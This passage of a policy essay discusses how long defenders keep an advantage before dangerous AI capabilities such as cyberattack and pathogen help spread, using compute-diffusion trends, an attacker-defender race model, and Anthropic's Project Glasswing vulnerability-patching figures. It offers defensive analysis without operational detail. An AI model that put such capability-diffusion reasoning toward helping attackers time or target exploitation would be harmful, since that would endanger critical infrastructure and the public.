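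Toner was responding to the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. She argues that a government can limit who builds the best AI by monitoring the largest computing clusters. But if it fears that a novice could use AI to attack the power grid, it has to restrict a fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. Controls would then become both more intrusive and less effective. Similarly, if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, inspectors would eventually have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

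Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer at either end. They can test models earlier to give defenders more warning, and they can delay the spread of a capability by keeping new models private for a while, which Toner supports. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as close to that point in a safety document.

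Toner's suggestions for using the time include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, developing a universal flu vaccine and helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security. Several of these need no AI. She offers them as a sketch because she is not an expert in infrastructure security or biosecurity.

### Why the buffer closes

The buffer closes eventually even if nobody steals or publishes a model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the performance a developer gets from an investment i as

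performance = fa(fh(i)),

where fh converts dollars into computing operations and fa converts operations into performance. Both improve over time. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a system to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test, and in 2021 it cost $5. The operations a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years, while better algorithms halved the operations needed every nine months. Over four years these two trends together cut the cost about 160-fold, from $1,000 to about $6, so they account for nearly all of the fall.

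Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of such gains. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets everyone get more from the same money. A large developer therefore reaches a dangerous capability first, a medium-sized company later and an individual last. By the time the others reach it, the large developer has a better model and can run many more copies. It can use that model for defence, for example to find software flaws before weaker models can.

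This advantage shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling, because the leader stops gaining while others catch up. It also helps only if the leader knows what its model can do. Pilz and colleagues warn that a developer may discover a dangerous ability only after releasing the model, when the period for preparation may already be over.

Estimates of the buffer's length depend on what ends it. Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. Defenders therefore have less time against an attacker who can afford the hardware for a large open model.

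### Harms that defenders cannot block in time

Having the better model does not help much where attack is far easier than defence. For example, Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable AI system for predicting how proteins behave may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker system. They think governments may have to restrict the spread of such capabilities and should prepare the means to do so in advance.

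Toner accepts that her strategy could fail. The buffer may be too short, infrastructure operators may find the necessary changes too hard, or a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She is pessimistic about a world in which several new threats arrive within a few years, and she does not apply her argument to AI systems that escape human control.

Restrictions are most needed where defence fails, but they will weaken with time there too, because Toner's point about fixed capabilities still applies. A partial solution is to control something else the attacker needs. Pilz and colleagues suggest laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA, which do not become easier to buy just because AI becomes cheaper to train.

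Later work mostly treats defence and control as complementary. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that preparation must reinforce the governance of open-weight models, not replace it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects some incidents to get past safeguards, so it recommends stronger infrastructure and institutions that can absorb them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this to release decisions by comparing the risk a model creates with what society can absorb at the time. A model too dangerous to release this year could then be acceptable in two years, but only if someone improves the defences in between.

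### A model of the race

Nagaraj and Lee describe the race between attackers and defenders with two equations. What they call prevention is again hardening here:

dA/dt = A[μ exp(−θP) − δ]

dP/dt = b − ξA

A is the attackers' capability. Unopposed, it grows at rate μ a year, and a share δ fades each year without upkeep. P is the amount of hardening in place. It slows the attackers' growth by the factor exp(−θP), because capability is less worth building when there are fewer openings. Defenders remove openings at a constant rate b, while attackers create new ones at rate ξA, in proportion to their capability.

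The yearly chance of an irreversible attack is proportional to A exp(−θP), so hardening lowers the danger both directly and by slowing the attackers. In a related calculation, Nagaraj and Lee let attackers choose how much to invest in capability. If θ is 1, a unit of hardening cuts the harm by 86 per cent in that calculation, compared with 63 per cent if the attackers' investment stayed the same.

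Defenders and attackers work at equal speed when A = b/ξ, and the attackers stop growing when P = ln(μ/δ)/θ. Nagaraj and Lee use μ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, θ = 1, b = 0.3 and ξ = 0.5, which give A = 0.6 and P = 1.61. This balance is unstable, so from some starting points hardening accumulates and the attackers' capability shrinks, while from others the attackers keep growing until no hardening is left.

Suppose time is measured in years, A is 0.3 today and defenders have not hardened anything. Defenders remove openings at a speed of 0.3, which is initially twice as fast as attackers create them (0.15). But the attackers' capability grows by 0.4 a year in proportional terms. It reaches 0.6 after two years, when the speeds are equal and P is only 0.16. Attackers then create openings faster than defenders remove them, and all the hardening is gone a little over three and a half years from today.

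If the defenders worked twice as fast from the same start, they would win. The attackers' capability would peak at about 0.55 after four and a half years and then decline. To win at the original speed, the defenders would have had to start about two and a quarter years earlier, when A was 0.12. The table gives the largest attacker capability that defenders can contain, calculated from the same equations.

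| Hardening already in place, P | Original speed (b = 0.3) | Twice the speed (b = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 1.84 |

Halving ξ, the rate at which attackers create openings, would double every figure in the middle column. While defences are weak, faster work therefore helps more than a design that exposes fewer new openings, but the design helps more once P passes 1.61.

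### Removing a dangerous action altogether

Hardening of this kind only makes an attack less likely. Three units of it cut the danger by 95 per cent, but the danger returns to its old level if the attackers' capability grows twentyfold. Removing the dangerous action, for example by withdrawing an AI agent's authority to make irreversible payments, reduces the danger to zero however capable the attackers become. An organisation can do this only where it can do without the function. A bank that limits what its software agents may do, for example, must still make payments.

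Detection has to keep pace with the attackers' capability. If that capability grows at rate g indefinitely and the discount rate is r, the total discounted cost of detection is proportional to 1/(r − g). With r at 10 per cent, Nagaraj and Lee's figures give a cost of 5 if attackers do not improve and 50 if they improve by 9 per cent a year. Deletion has a one-off cost of 2 in both cases. They caution that the two measures serve different purposes, since detection limits reversible damage and deletion prevents an irreversible loss.

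Real growth is far outside that range. British officials measured a nearly sixfold rise over 18 months in the number of steps completed in a simulated cyberattack, which implies a doubling about every seven months, or a g of about 1.2. At that rate, the formula has no finite answer. Over three years, detection that kept pace would cost about nine times as much as detection against attackers who did not improve. But completed steps are only a rough measure of what attackers can do, and the calculation holds the price of detection constant. If AI made detection cheaper as quickly as it improved attacks, spending would not have to rise, but Nagaraj and Lee's model leaves out the defenders' own AI.

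The model is untested and its numbers are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee say that the attackers' growth rate, which determines most of the results, still has to be estimated. For cyber defence, the most doubtful assumption is that hardening slows the attackers' growth. AI companies improve their models mainly to sell them, and will not slow down because hospitals have patched their software. If A keeps growing regardless of P, any fixed b eventually falls behind, and defenders can keep up only by working faster every year or by deleting what they can.

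Deletion also keeps its advantage better than other hardening does. When more capable attackers can find new kinds of openings (ξ > 0), as with AI that finds unknown flaws in existing software, the cost of ordinary hardening also rises with their capability. This limits its advantage over detection. If ξ were zero, ordinary hardening would become ever cheaper relative to detection as g approached r.

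### Early access for defenders

The clearest attempt to use a buffer began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The organisations were to repair important software before attackers had comparable models. This is the kind of defender-first window that Commey analyses.

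By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than on finding them. On 2 June the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the security industry and open-source maintainers among those the company had worked with. A week after the extension, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards, so the first partners had a nine-week head start over ordinary users.

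In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If Schneier is right, attackers using those models could have found many of the same flaws, and the partners had little or no head start. The later tests of Kimi K3 do not settle whether Mythos was ahead of its closed rivals in April.

### How fast defenders patched

Anthropic itself also searched open-source software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Build Fast with AI, relays Anthropic's count of 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 projects, 6,202 of them probably serious. Security firms checked 1,752 and confirmed 90.6 per cent as real.

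By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to software maintainers, who had patched 75. The company expected many more patches within its 90-day disclosure period and thought it had missed some unannounced ones. But it acknowledged that its reports were adding to the load on an overstretched system.

Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, which is hard to reconcile with only 75 of the 530 reported flaws having been patched. If Anthropic had sent its reports evenly over the 45 days since the launch, and each unpatched flaw had the same chance of being patched every day, a two-week average would mean that maintainers had patched about 70 per cent. They had patched 14 per cent, which implies an average of nearly five months under the same assumptions. The two-week figure may count only completed patches, which would leave out the slowest cases, or Anthropic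 may have sent most of its reports shortly before the update. Schneier also finds the data puzzling and criticises the company for withholding details.

The speed of patching matters because attackers catch up quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lag behind leading models by four to seven months. If that lag holds, counting from 7 April, anyone would be able to get a model like Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. If patches take two weeks on average, maintainers would have fixed almost every flaw reported in April by August. If patches take five months on average, more than two-fifths of those flaws would still be open in August and about a quarter in November.

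Unreported flaws make the delay longer. If nine-tenths of the 6,202 suspected flaws are real, Anthropic would need nearly 16 months to report them all at the pace of its first 45 days. More staff or better automated checking could shorten that time, and either would help defenders more than a model that finds still more flaws.

Well-resourced organisations can fix flaws much faster. Build Fast with AI reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release of its Firefox browser, though some may not have been serious. Mozilla controls its own code and can send updates straight to users. A volunteer who maintains a small program has less time to write a patch and no way to make others install it, and attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw. If an organisation relies on 20 such programs, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being safe in time, the chance that all of them are is only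 12 per cent.
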